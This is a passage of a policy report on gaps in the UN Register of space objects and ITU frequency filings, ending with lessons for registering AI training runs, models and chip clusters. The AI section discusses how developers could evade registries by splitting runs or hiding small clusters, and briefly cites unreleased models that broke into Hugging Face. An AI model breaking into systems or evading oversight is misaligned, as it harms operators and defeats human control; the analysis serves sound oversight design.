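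If the ITU approves the entry, the operator gains what the rules call international recognition. Other governments must take its frequencies into account when they assign their own, and a station that breaks the rules and interferes with it must stop interfering at once. If the system seems to have stopped working, or is not operating as described, the ITU can ask the government for an explanation and eventually cancel the entry, which ends this protection. The government can contest a cancellation.

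#### Does the benefit explain better filing?

Governments may take more care over ITU filings than over UN registration because a satellite company that cannot rely on its frequencies may have no business, whereas an entry in the UN Register brings it almost nothing. There is some evidence for this. The Secretariat found unregistered satellites in large constellations even where a party to the Registration Convention had filed for their frequencies with the ITU and so knew about them. Governments likewise transferred the Artemis satellite's frequency filings to Britain but not its registration.

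China also files plans with the ITU long before launch, but has taken a year or more to tell UNOOSA about satellites already in orbit. The UN Register accepts only objects that have been launched, which explains part of this difference but not the delay after launch.

There are three reasons not to credit the benefit alone. First, Starlink and OneWeb reached 94% registration on the UN Register without the benefit. A government willing to do the paperwork can keep good records even if its companies gain nothing.

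Second, the ITU has deadlines, fees and staff who can question an entry. Allison lists no equivalent in the Registration Convention. The ITU's threat to cancel an entry matters because operators want to keep their protection, whereas few would care if UNOOSA could remove a satellite from its register.

Third, it is unclear whether ITU filings are better overall. Allison gives no count of satellites that transmit without a proper entry, so there is no ITU figure to compare with the registration share. She notes that military satellites, small satellites and satellites that change countries cause problems for both registers.

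The evidence supports the narrower claim that protection gives operators a strong reason to file, and to file early. Protection does not make them file accurately, so the ITU relies on deadlines and checks, which it has had to strengthen as constellations have grown.

*The need to improve registration practices*, a preprint on the Secure World Foundation's website, recommends that states create incentives for one another to register satellites properly. This may be more realistic than giving UN registration a legal benefit like the one ITU registration has, because governments would have to agree on new rules to do that.

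#### Filing for satellites that may never fly

Anyone who wants frequencies and orbits that another applicant has already filed for has to coordinate with that applicant, even if it has launched nothing. Governments can therefore gain by filing for more satellites than their companies will ever launch. Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* explains that a country can file for such a constellation before it has the rockets to launch it. Qianfan had only about 200 satellites in orbit at the time.

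Seven years was too short to launch a constellation of thousands of satellites, but letting one working satellite meet the deadline for a whole network made it easy to reserve frequencies without using them. In 2015 governments decided it was too early to regulate this. In 2019 they kept the one-satellite rule and added later targets for large communications constellations. An operator must now launch 10% of its planned fleet within nine years of filing, 50% within 12 and all of it within 14. If it misses a target, the ITU reduces its entry.

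The first target would require about 24,400 of the 244,000 satellites in the Chinese filings to be in orbit after nine years, more than twice Starlink's working fleet at the end of 2025. Until then, the filings can affect other operators' plans even if few of the satellites exist.

A large filing may be made in good faith. An expert at a Chinese regulation centre told China Daily that operators often adjust the scale of a constellation between filing and launch. The ITU also requires plans before anyone can be sure how many satellites an operator will build. But many plans seem to stall. An ITU notice to governments listed networks whose seven-year deadlines would fall in the second half of 2025 and for which it had apparently not received the final notification. In December 2025 the ITU sent a similar reminder about deadlines in the second half of 2026 (ITU, 2025). Some of these governments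 may only have been late with their paperwork.

The UN Register leaves out some satellites that are in orbit, while the ITU's records include systems that may never be built. Under the 2019 rules, governments must report launches for their large communications constellations to the ITU, which publishes the information. UNOOSA could compare those reports with its own register and ask the government that filed for the frequencies about any missing satellite. That government may not be the right one to register the satellite, but it should know who the operator is.

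## The register in 2023 to 2026: falling coverage and attempts at repair

By late 2023, governments had registered 15,550 of the almost 17,000 satellites ever launched, or about 91%, according to UNOOSA. The office's website listed the share as about 88% in July 2025 and about 85% in February 2026. Governments registered more satellites in 2025 than in any earlier year, but launches grew much faster than registrations.

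### How far the share fell

The website gives percentages without the underlying counts, and some published figures mix old and new data. When the British-funded Registration Project began, SpaceWatch.Global reported that governments had registered 85% of nearly 14,000 satellites. UNOOSA's later figures imply about 13,300 registrations by the start of 2023, or 95% of 14,000, so at least one of SpaceWatch.Global's numbers was out of date.

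UNOOSA caused similar confusion in September 2025, when its slides on good registration practice listed 19,928 registered objects out of 21,750 launched, or about 91.5%. Six weeks earlier, its website had said 88%. The figure for registered objects fits the office's other totals, but the figure for launched objects looks several months old, because it is only about 1,400 higher than at the end of 2024, in a year when more than 4,400 satellites were launched.

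The most reliable recent count is in UNOOSA's *From Strategy to Action* (2025), its annual report for 2024, which gives 18,123 registered objects out of 20,339 launched by the end of 2024. In 2025, UNOOSA received a record 2,636 registrations. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026) reports that the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, counted 4,434 satellites launched that year, 65% more than in 2024.

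Combining these figures gives a rough series. Launches and registrations run to the same date in each row.

| Date of count | Launched | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Almost 17,000 | 15,550 | 91% |
| End of 2023 (calculated) | About 17,650 | About 15,690 | 89% |
| End of 2024 | 20,339 | 18,123 | 89% |
| End of 2025 (calculated) | About 24,770 | About 20,760 | 84% |
| February 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 85% |

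The calculated rows are approximate because the trade group counts only satellites, while UNOOSA also counts probes, crewed craft and space station parts. But the calculated figure for the end of 2025 is close to the website's figure two months later, so the fall in coverage is probably real.

Nearly all of the drop in coverage since the end of 2023 happened in 2025. In 2024 governments registered 2,434 objects, and about 2,690 satellites went up. In 2025 registrations grew by 8% and launches by 65%. The number of unregistered objects rose from about 2,200 to about 4,000 in twelve months.

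By the end of 2025, governments had registered less than 59% of the satellites launched that year. The 59% figure comes from dividing the 2,636 registrations made in 2025 by that year's launches, but some of those registrations were for older satellites. For example, the American notes of January and February 2025 covered launches from October and December 2024.

The same caution applies to the whole period since late 2023. The total number of registrations grew by about 5,200 and the total number of satellites launched by about 7,800, a ratio of 67%. The ratio is 71% if calculated from UNOOSA's 85% figure and a round total of 25,000 satellites launched. Both figures are upper limits on the share of newly launched satellites that governments had registered. That share should rise as late filings arrive, as it did for the launch years in the 2018 audit.

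Our World in Data's *Annual number of objects launched into space* (2026), a popular source of launch figures, is closer to a full count than the coverage of around 88% stated in its caveat. Its data come from UNOOSA's Online Index, which held about 17,000 objects in 2023, the same as UNOOSA's total for all launches. The index also lists working spacecraft that no state has registered, so the chart can't be used as a count of registrations.

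### Why satellites are missing

A satellite can be missing from the register because its government never files, files late, or has a filing still pending at the UN. No published count breaks down the roughly 4,000 unregistered objects by cause, but the evidence suggests that late filing is the main one.

#### States that never file

Of the 47 participants in UNOOSA's 2023 study, 38 had registered at least one object and five had never launched anything. The other four, Armenia, Estonia, Portugal and Rwanda, had apparently launched satellites without registering any. Armenia and Portugal filed for the first time in 2024, as did Ireland and Qatar. Bahrain and Djibouti, two of the five that had launched nothing by the time of the study, were among the filers that UNOOSA and its register page listed in 2025.

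Countries new to space are joining the system, often soon after their first launch, and those that stay out have few satellites. The 2018 audit attributed only 55 of the satellites missing from the register to non-participating states, and even several times that number would explain little of the present gap.

#### States that file late

Late filing leaves more satellites unregistered as launches increase, even if no government takes longer to file. If every state filed exactly four months after launch, about 900 satellites would be waiting for registration at any time at the 2024 launch rate, and almost 1,500 at the 2025 rate.

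The United States also seems to have fallen further behind. Its note on launches in October 2024 was dated 7 January 2025, so the country ended 2024 about three months behind. The latest American filing that UNOOSA was processing on 23 February 2026 covered May and June 2025. Unless UNOOSA had already finished processing a later one, every American satellite launched in the second half of 2025 was unregistered at the end of the year.

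Starlink would account for many of these. SpaceX made more than 120 Starlink launches in 2025. At 25 satellites per launch, six months of launches would come to about 1,500 satellites, more than a third of all the objects missing from the register. In 2021, prompt American filing kept 94% of mega-constellation satellites registered. The United States launches so many satellites that a delay of a few months in its filings can lower the worldwide registration rate.

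China is slower to register its satellites but launches fewer of them. Its only filing in the February 2026 queue was sent in December 2024 and covered launches in 2023. Unless the UN had already processed a newer filing, China had not yet filed for its 2024 and 2025 launches, which included the first batches of both its planned mega-constellations.

#### Filings waiting at the UN

On 23 February 2026, UNOOSA listed 24 submissions as being processed. Germany and Russia had three each, and Finland, Japan and the United States had two each. The other twelve came from eleven governments and the weather-satellite organisation EUMETSAT. These numbers do not show how many satellites were waiting, because a submission may cover a single CubeSat or several hundred Starlink satellites.

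The list for 28 July 2025 had 20 submissions. Five of them, from China, Germany, Italy, Japan and Pakistan, were still listed seven months later, in February 2026. By then the UN had had the Chinese submission for almost 14 months. All four American submissions were no longer listed.

This queue probably has little effect on the registration share, because UNOOSA can enter data in the register well before the UN publishes them, as it did with the Chinese filing and Britain's O3b transfers. A document listed as "being processed" may also have been published already. New Zealand's was issued in December but was still on the February list. Processing includes translation, so some of these documents may have been waiting only for other language versions.

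The queue matters more to people who want to read the filings. They could normally search the Online Index, but it was offline, and UNOOSA gave no date for its return. Our World in Data dates its copy of the index to 25 February 2026, two days after the date on UNOOSA's list of submissions, so the outage may have been partial or may have started later. While the index was down, governments also lost the easiest way to check which of their satellites they had failed to register.

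UNOOSA has little money to work faster. In 2024 it had 42 staff, a regular budget of $4.32 million and another $1.29 million in donations and in-kind support. These resources also covered disaster mapping, training courses and the running of COPUOS. That year it received notices of more than 730 re-entries as well as the 2,434 registrations. Its deputy director, Driss El-Hadani, wrote in the annual report that the office's tasks had grown significantly while its resources had stayed largely the same.

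The UN's cash shortage has made this worse. UNOOSA's director told governments in May 2025 that the shortage was critically affecting the office's work, according to COPUOS's *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025). The subcommittee noted that the office could not afford everything governments had asked it to do. The shortage could explain slow translation and a delayed website, but not why a government takes a year to send its data.

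### What registrars told the UN

The best evidence on how governments handle registration is UNOOSA's 2023 study. The office sent a questionnaire to all permanent missions in Vienna and interviewed more than 75 officials and experts. The office also used the register and a May 2023 meeting of registration officials as sources.

Neither China nor Russia was among the 46 governments that took part, so the study cannot explain the practice of two of the three largest space powers. Participation was voluntary, so governments that take registration seriously were probably overrepresented. UNOOSA anonymised the answers and usually attributes them to "some" or "several" participants. Anonymity may have encouraged officials to admit gaps, but it also means nobody can compare an official's answers with their country's filings.

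#### Choosing who registers

Officials who thought the state with its "hands on the joystick" should register a satellite still had to agree on this with other governments, and they did so in different ways. Some governments that host launches have standing agreements with other states covering every launch. One government requires an exchange of letters between foreign ministries. In a shared launch of several CubeSats, the state that had agreed to register a satellite gave the launch company a written promise to do so.

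A few governments saw no need to consult anyone because they used ownership to decide who should register a satellite. When a satellite has several launching states, another government may apply a different test, so two states may register it or none may. Officials also said it could be hard to find the right person to consult abroad, especially when the other government knew little about what its own company was doing.

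States with launch sites usually leave the registration of foreign satellites to their customers' governments, except for "a registration of last resort". Officials planning new spaceports expected to do the same. This is sensible because the host state has no control over the satellite, but it puts more of the work on governments with less experience. Several officials said that countries new to space needed help to understand the consequences when one of their universities launches a satellite from abroad.

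Some of these host countries were considering supplementary registries for foreign satellites launched from their territory. Such a list would let them keep track of satellites for which they might be liable, but it would not give an unregistered satellite a state of registry.

Selling a satellite in orbit can leave it without a state of registry. Some governments said they would remove a satellite from their national registry once it had been sold abroad, but the buyer's country might be unable to register it if that country was not a launching state. One of these governments guards against this by requiring the seller to provide a letter in which the foreign buyer says that its government will register the satellite. The letter is useful evidence of intent, but the buyer cannot bind its government. Another official said a sale had surprised their government, which was still discussing what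 to do.

#### Reasons for not filing

Officials gave several reasons for leaving satellites off the register:

- their country had not joined the Convention
- students had built the satellite for education or demonstration
- the satellite had already fallen back to Earth
- they expected another state to register it
- their country was not a launching state
- the operator had not yet sent the information

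The first and fifth are legally sound, though states in either position can report voluntarily. The second and third are not, at least for parties to the Convention. The Convention has no exception for student satellites, and a satellite that has re-entered should have both an entry and a notice that it is no longer in orbit. The other two describe poor coordination and delay, which better contact between officials could reduce.

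The study also found that some states regarded military and intelligence satellites as "deniable" and thought they did not need to be registered, although the Convention makes no exception for them.

Re-entry notices were a common weakness. Fewer than a third of the participants that were parties to the Convention said they sent them or would do so. Some of the others had not yet had a satellite come down. UNOOSA received 730 notices in 2024, which shows that it can receive them in bulk, but the total is weak evidence of how many governments send them.

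#### How soon is "practicable"?

Officials interpreted "as soon as practicable" to mean anything from days to years, depending partly on how often their government files. A government that files once a year may hold a satellite's data for eleven months. Some governments wait for an international designator before filing, and others wait until the satellite has left the space station or spacecraft that carried it up.

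These reasons explain a delay of weeks or a few months, but not years. One government can file about two weeks after it gets the final orbit. A country with far more satellites may need longer, but filing by spreadsheet on a fixed date each month would remove much of the extra work.

One official thought companies had their own reason to cooperate, because they wanted "the prestige and publicity" of a registered satellite. These may help a start-up seeking investors, but they are unlikely to make an established operator press its government to file faster, since customers can buy its service whether or not the satellite is registered.

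### Portal, toolkit and contact points

UNOOSA's most ambitious repair is an online portal through which governments would submit their registrations. In the foreword to the 2023 study, the director expected the office to digitise the register in 2024, but another part of the study gave 2025 as the launch year for the new version. In May 2025 the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee noted that work was continuing. That September, UNOOSA's slides listed "modernization of the UN Register" as still to come.

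A portal could reject an impossible figure, such as the inclination of 348 degrees in Russia's filing for a cargo ship, before it reached the register. Staff would have less to copy and check, and a large operator's government could upload a month of launches at once. COPUOS had asked UNOOSA to consider how to process filings for constellations efficiently as part of this work.

A portal would do less about the main cause of the gap, because most of the delay for China and the United States comes before the data reach Vienna. An easier form may encourage governments to file more often, but it does not set a deadline. A portal might help more if it sent reminders, for instance by showing each country which of its satellites in the tracking catalogue it seems not to have registered.

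On 11 September 2025, UNOOSA presented the *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices*, a guide for officials. Its four parts cover setting up a national registry, maintaining it, reporting to the UN and adapting to new kinds of mission. It recommends a formal legal basis, public access and a named authority in charge. It also advises governments to coordinate before a launch, keep a contact at each operator, and update entries when space objects are sold or re-enter the atmosphere.

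Most of the toolkit repeats Resolution 62/101 and the 2019 guideline, and it creates no new duties. Its most likely users are governments setting up a registry for the first time. Britain paid for both the toolkit and the 2023 study, so even this modest work depended on one government's donation.

The network of national contacts may be the most useful repair for its cost. In 2023, personal contact led governments to register older satellites. The officials in the 2023 study wanted an annual meeting, but the second one took place two years after the first, during the Legal Subcommittee's session in May 2025. The network would be more useful with the United States, the largest filer, which was not on the 2023 list.

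Membership of the Convention has also grown slightly. Ten of the governments in the 2023 study were not parties to it. The Philippines joined in May 2024 and Malaysia in September 2025. Malaysia's space law had come fully into force at the start of 2025, which is consistent with several officials telling UNOOSA that writing a national law prepares a country to join the treaties.

### Article XI and the anniversary

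Since 2024 the working group on the space treaties has focused on Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, which loosely requires states to share information about their space activities. Some governments use this article to report satellites they cannot register, and the group has been writing a voluntary standard template for such reports.

At the Legal Subcommittee's session in May 2025, one delegation wanted to use Article XI for missions involving several space objects, for activities on the Moon and for announcements before launch. The register is poorly suited to all three because it records objects one at a time, after launch. The same delegation suggested that governments might enter their own information into a catalogue kept by UNOOSA.

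The subcommittee had less time for these questions in 2026. Its session ran from 15 to 22 April, with 12 formal meetings, down from 20 in 2025, and COPUOS limited most statements to three minutes. UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026) describes the arrangements as an exceptional measure. Working groups could meet informally on the two days before the session and the two days after it.

On 21 April the group's chair, Franziska Knur, reported general agreement on the draft template. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Outer Space*, records her saying the group meant to finish it at the next session. The group also thought a searchable collection of Article XI reports would be "desirable". It asked her to consult observers and others during the June meeting of COPUOS and prepare a draft final report. The International Institute of Space Law had sent the subcommittee an expert report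 on the subject, according to IISL (2026).

The United States supports more reporting of this kind but not new law. In a statement to the subcommittee, recorded in another transcript of the United Nations' *Outer Space*, it said that it had made several Article XI submissions since 2024 and urged others to be equally open about their plans for the Moon. It also said that the existing legal framework was effective and needed no further binding agreements. COPUOS works by consensus, so the US position makes a treaty deadline for registration very unlikely for now.

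A good template would make reports like the Dutch and British ones easier to find and compare. After a sale in orbit, the buyer's government could also use it to say who was operating the satellite without claiming to be the state of registry. But an Article XI report does not replace registration. If a launching state treated it as an easier alternative, the public would learn about the satellite but not which state had jurisdiction over it.

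UNOOSA had hoped to use the Convention's 50th anniversary, on 15 September 2026, to build momentum for better registration. That spring, governments were still discussing a voluntary form for reporting under a different treaty, and UNOOSA's main search tool had been offline.

### A legal record or a traffic tool?

UNOOSA describes the register in its annual report as a mechanism for identifying the state responsible for each space object. It adds in the toolkit slides that the register is meant to provide "essential data" for tracking objects, avoiding collisions and limiting debris, which requires different information from identifying the responsible state.

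One argument for the wider role is that many countries operate satellites but have no tracking stations, and a UN service would be open to all of them. One official in the 2023 study argued that servicing missions and debris removal would need up-to-date positions, and that an updated register was "key to transparency". Another government was considering adding two-line elements, a standard format for orbital data, to its national registry. In 2024 world leaders also invited COPUOS to explore new frameworks for coordinating space traffic.

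But the register's orbital figures are too old and too coarse to prevent collisions. Speeding up the UN's processing wouldn't help much, because even a two-line element set goes out of date within days. To keep the register current, governments would have to send a continuous stream of data for thousands of satellites, mostly copied from operators and trackers who could publish it directly.

The register also omits most of the hazards in orbit, because most states do not register debris. A tracking catalogue covers both debris and satellites, and its operators can add an object without agreement on who launched it.

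A legal record has to keep information that a traffic service could discard, such as the launching states of a satellite that fell to Earth ten years ago. It also needs a government's formal acknowledgement, which takes time. Traffic data would arrive too late to be useful if every change of orbit had to go through a diplomatic mission, but the legal record would lose much of its value as an official statement by the state if operators could change entries themselves.

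The better course is to keep the two systems separate and connect them. A register entry can already include the operator's contact details or website. If both systems used the international designator, someone could look up the government responsible for a tracked object, and go from the register to the operator's current data. Governments seem to be moving towards separate systems, since COPUOS set up an expert group in 2025 on tracking and monitoring space objects. Even for this limited role, the register would first need entries for the 4,000 or so objects missing from it.

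## What the record implies for registering AI training runs and models

Companies make a large AI model in a training run, during which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Regulators often measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the chips perform. No international body keeps a register of these runs or the resulting models. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the only binding treaty on AI, and it creates no duty aimed at general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A few governments require developers to notify them, and researchers have proposed registries that go further.

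Hardly any published work seems to compare these schemes with the UN Register. Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* describes a blog post by Verity Harding, a researcher at DeepMind and Cambridge, who saw the treaty as a guide for international AI rules, but this comparison does not cover the register. Designers of AI registries have mostly borrowed from medicine, chemicals and arms control instead.

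### Duties that already exist

The closest existing rule is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the text in force, consolidated in July 2026. When a general-purpose model reaches the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP set in Article 51, or when it becomes known that the model will, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risks that no company has reported, it can designate the model as having systemic risks. It must also publish and update a list of such models, while protecting trade secrets. No official list seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

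The Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

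Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a Chinese commentary on unreleased models, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that it need not give notice of a model it keeps for internal use, however large. The rule that the two weeks can start before a model reaches the threshold counts against this argument, since a company usually knows the size of a run during training. But the rule may only bring the deadline forward for models that the company intends to sell. The exclusion matters because unreleased models can do damage. Zhang gives the example of models that OpenAI was still testing, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

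The AI Act as adopted also provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or recruitment. *AICat* (2025) found that a provider must register a system before putting it on the market but does not have to name the AI models inside it. The database would therefore not show which products depend on a particular model.

Under rules from 2021, China requires developers to file with a national algorithm registry within ten days of publishing an algorithm that generates content or could influence public opinion. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes this registry and a 2023 US presidential order that required reports on current and planned training above 10²⁶ FLOP. The order ended in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes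 them as mainly about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A bill introduced in the US House in June 2026 would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

### What researchers have proposed

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued early on for registration as a simple way to collect basic facts. Hadfield then worked with McKernon and colleagues to design national registries in detail. Developers would file before releasing a model to the public and check their entries twice a year. The registries would not license models or set safety standards. They could recognise each other's entries, and countries might eventually share a single registry.

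The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce the ban, it would require governments to report smaller runs in advance and to keep a register of chip clusters. The register would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

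Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed reports on how data centres use their chips and an international agency to monitor national rules. The proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) would instead register AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, and every copy an agent makes of itself.

| Scheme | Status | What goes on record | When |
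|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register | In operation | Each space object | After launch, "as soon as practicable" |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks |
| China's algorithm registry | In operation | Algorithms that generate content or could influence opinion | Within ten days of publication |
| McKernon and colleagues | Proposal | Frontier models, grouped in families | Before public release, then checked twice a year |
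| Scher and colleagues | Draft treaty | Training runs above 10²² FLOP | Before the run starts |
| Scher and colleagues | Draft treaty | Chip clusters above 16 H100s | Within 120 days of entry into force, then every 90 days |
| *Law at the Speed of AI* | Proposal | AI agents and their copies | Before deployment |

### What counts as one entry

Satellites are fairly easy to count. Among some 6,500 objects, McDowell found only 52 whose inclusion was in doubt. Models are harder to count because a developer may retrain one many times and release several versions of each result. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group related models into families and keep full information only on the most capable ones. That would reduce paperwork, but a version that is especially good at something dangerous might not get its own entry.

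If a registry lists training runs instead, developers can split a large run into several that each stay below the threshold. The draft treaty counts fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, as a run, but developers would not have to report a fine-tuning run below 10²² FLOP. According to Zhang, California's law deals with this by adding the compute used for retraining to the model's total.

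A compute threshold also becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make future models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP considerably more capable than models trained with the same amount today. Someone would have to keep lowering the threshold, whereas the Registration Convention's threshold, reaching orbit, has never needed adjustment.

Chip clusters are the closest AI equivalent of satellites. They are physical, stay in one place and consist of parts with serial numbers. Although a register of clusters would not show what anyone had trained, governments could agree on what belonged in it much more easily than they could for a register of training runs or models.

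### Which government files

Suppose a company in state A trains a model in a data centre it rents in state B. The draft treaty tells each government to report runs by any entity within its jurisdiction. Both governments could decide that this covers the run, or each could leave it to the other. In the 2018 study, 51 satellites were missing from the UN Register because of similar disputes and confusion.

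A simple solution would be a treaty requiring two governments to file for each training run. The developer's government would describe the run, and the host government would describe the computers. Space law allows only one state to register a satellite, and that state has jurisdiction over it, but an entry for a training run need not confer jurisdiction on anyone. If only one government filed, the registry's staff would know which other government to ask.

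The host state should register the clusters themselves, as the draft treaty provides. This resembles the proposal that launch-site states should register satellites that no other state will register. It suits data centres better because the host state can send an inspector or cut off the electricity, whereas France cannot control a foreign satellite after launching it from French Guiana.

The EU avoids the problem by making the company notify the Commission directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all received the AI Office's first requests, so the office is not limiting itself to European companies. Direct filing also avoids the delays that the UN Register faces because its filings pass through ministries and diplomatic missions. But no government vouches for the information. An international registry could take technical data from companies and still require a government to confirm each entry.

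### Filing before or after the event

Delays as long as those at the UN Register would be worse for AI, because a company might replace a model before its entry appeared. A fixed deadline is therefore worth having, and governments are willing to set one in domestic or regional law, as the EU and China have done. It is less clear whether companies will meet such deadlines, since the EU has been able to enforce its own for only four months.

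Filing before release, as McKernon and colleagues propose, would put a model on record before the public could use it. But a developer would never have to file for a model it kept to itself, even one that did most of the company's research. Filing before training starts would cover these models too. It would also give outsiders their only chance to watch the run as it happens, whereas trackers can examine a satellite for years after launch.

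A drawback of advance filings is that a training run may change or fail, just as some constellations filed with the ITU may never fly. Scher and colleagues would let the developer make a set of small changes agreed in advance and report them as it made them. A short second filing stating the compute actually used would distinguish finished models from abandoned plans.

### What an entry says

McKernon and colleagues list about a dozen items, including the number of parameters (roughly, the model's size), the compute and data used in training, the hardware, the results of safety tests and the functions of the model. Some items are easier to evade than others. A developer could answer "a description of the functions" with a stock phrase, like the one under which the United States files both a space telescope and a spy satellite. Amounts of compute and counts of chips are harder to state vaguely,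 though a developer can still give a false number.

Checking the number requires far more disclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two kinds of record that a data centre could keep. The first lists each job's type, size and project, and an operator could probably fake it. The second is a transcript that includes the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights, so an inspector could repeat the training and compare the results. The draft treaty would similarly give inspectors supervised access to all training code and data.

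Detailed records of AI training runs cannot be public, because they contain trade secrets and could help someone else build a dangerous model. But the UN Register's gaps came to light largely because outsiders such as the astronomer Jonathan McDowell could read it, and they could not check a confidential AI registry in the same way. The best compromise is a short public entry listing the developer, the responsible government, the date and an approximate amount of compute, with a confidential file for inspectors.

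#### Military training runs

Secret military work would be the hardest to include. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Registration Convention has no such exception, and governments have registered most of their secret satellites, though under vague descriptions. Rival powers could see the satellites anyway, so registering them revealed little, and leaving them out could prompt a complaint. A government that trains a model in a secret facility would lack these reasons to register it, because it may expect nobody to notice.

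The draft treaty makes no exception for governments' own training runs, which inspectors from both the United States and China would have to attend and approve. Neither military is likely to accept this soon. A confidential exchange of cluster locations would be a smaller step. It has a precedent in the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged site diagrams for strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

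### Sales and later changes

The Convention does not require governments to report when a satellite changes owner. AI registries would need stricter rules because models change more often than satellites do. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice give the AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), they must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, and within five days of a confirmed update to the model. Including the five-day deadline is better than requiring twice-yearly updates alone, since a company might retrain a model several times in six months.

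The draft treaty is strictest about chips. A government would have to give 14 days' notice before any transfer and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Space law has no equivalent of either rule. The transfer rule would prevent double listings like that of the satellite Sirius 1, which two countries still list, and the destruction rule would prevent outdated entries like those left when countries fail to report that a satellite has come down, as they often do.

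### What the filer gains

A satellite operator gains almost nothing from an entry in the UN Register, while an entry in the ITU's register protects its frequencies. Most designers of AI registries have seen the need for an incentive to register. McKernon and colleagues would fine developers who do not file, but their main incentive is a requirement that business customers check that a model is on the registry before using it. Belfield would let a country import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified the country's rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes legal protections for those who register their agents.

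The customer check would cost little and would probably work well for commercial models. A developer without an entry would lose sales, and its customers would do much of the enforcement. But the check puts no pressure on an army or a company that uses a model only internally. Belfield's condition would also affect governments, as long as they depended on imported chips. It would have little influence on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on a country able to make its own.

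Benefits can also distort what countries file. If a country received chips in proportion to its registered plans, it would have a reason to exaggerate them, as satellite companies do at the ITU. A simple right to sell or import would carry less of that risk.

### Finding what nobody reported

Foreign radar can find a satellite without anyone's permission, so gaps in the UN Register are visible. A training run happens inside a building, and from outside it may look much like the ordinary work of answering customers' questions.

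Belfield is optimistic about detection because frontier training is physical, concentrated and expensive. Scher and colleagues give more specific estimates, which depend on the size of the cluster:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | How easily others could find it |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | Hard to hide, because of its size and power use |
| About 10,000 | Intelligence services could probably find it |
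| About 1,000 | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 | May be quite difficult to find |

The same researchers estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that speed, 1,600 H100s, which would cost roughly $50 million, would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about ten weeks. A cluster that intelligence services might miss could therefore train a model large enough to require notice in Europe. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months would take 10,000 chips, which would be much harder to conceal.

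Power use can help inspectors locate a data centre, but they can learn little from it about what the chips are doing. Chip records are more promising because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare production and sales with the chips that governments had declared. Sales records would then serve the same purpose as the US tracking catalogue does for satellites. They would be least reliable for chips that were smuggled or sold before the system began. The draft treaty would also rely on whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

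Even a complete list of chips would not show how their owners used them. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to find out. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later report some of this information remotely, but the researchers expect good ones to take two to five years to develop. Until then, a registry could credibly calculate what share of large data centres had been registered, but not what share of training runs, because nobody would know how many runs had taken place.

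The EU relies partly on people with inside knowledge. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These may uncover a large training run at a private company with many employees. They are less likely to work in a country where an informer would go to prison.

### One model, many copies

A satellite is in one place and has one controller at a time, so a single state of registry makes sense. When New Skies acquired a satellite from Lockheed Martin, for example, Lockheed Martin no longer had it. But anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly, and the copies can run in many countries at once. A developer can therefore sell the weights and keep a copy, as can a thief who has stolen them.

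An entry in an AI registry can identify who trained a model and which government should answer questions about its origin, but not who controls the model now, which is the main thing that registration is supposed to establish for a satellite. Trackers can confirm that a satellite has burned up, but a developer that deletes a model's weights cannot prove that no copy survives, so a registry cannot reliably record the end of a model's life.

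The problem is greatest for models whose developers have published the weights. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were freely available. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could no longer stop people from using these models and could only try to prevent large amounts of further training.

A registry could identify exact copies by a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of weights. Any further training changes the fingerprint, so this method would help with honest users but fail with anyone trying to disguise a model. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording each copy of an agent and cancelling the credentials of copies that misbehave. This could work where agents need credentials to make payments or sign contracts, but not for a copy running privately on someone's own computers, which needs no credentials.

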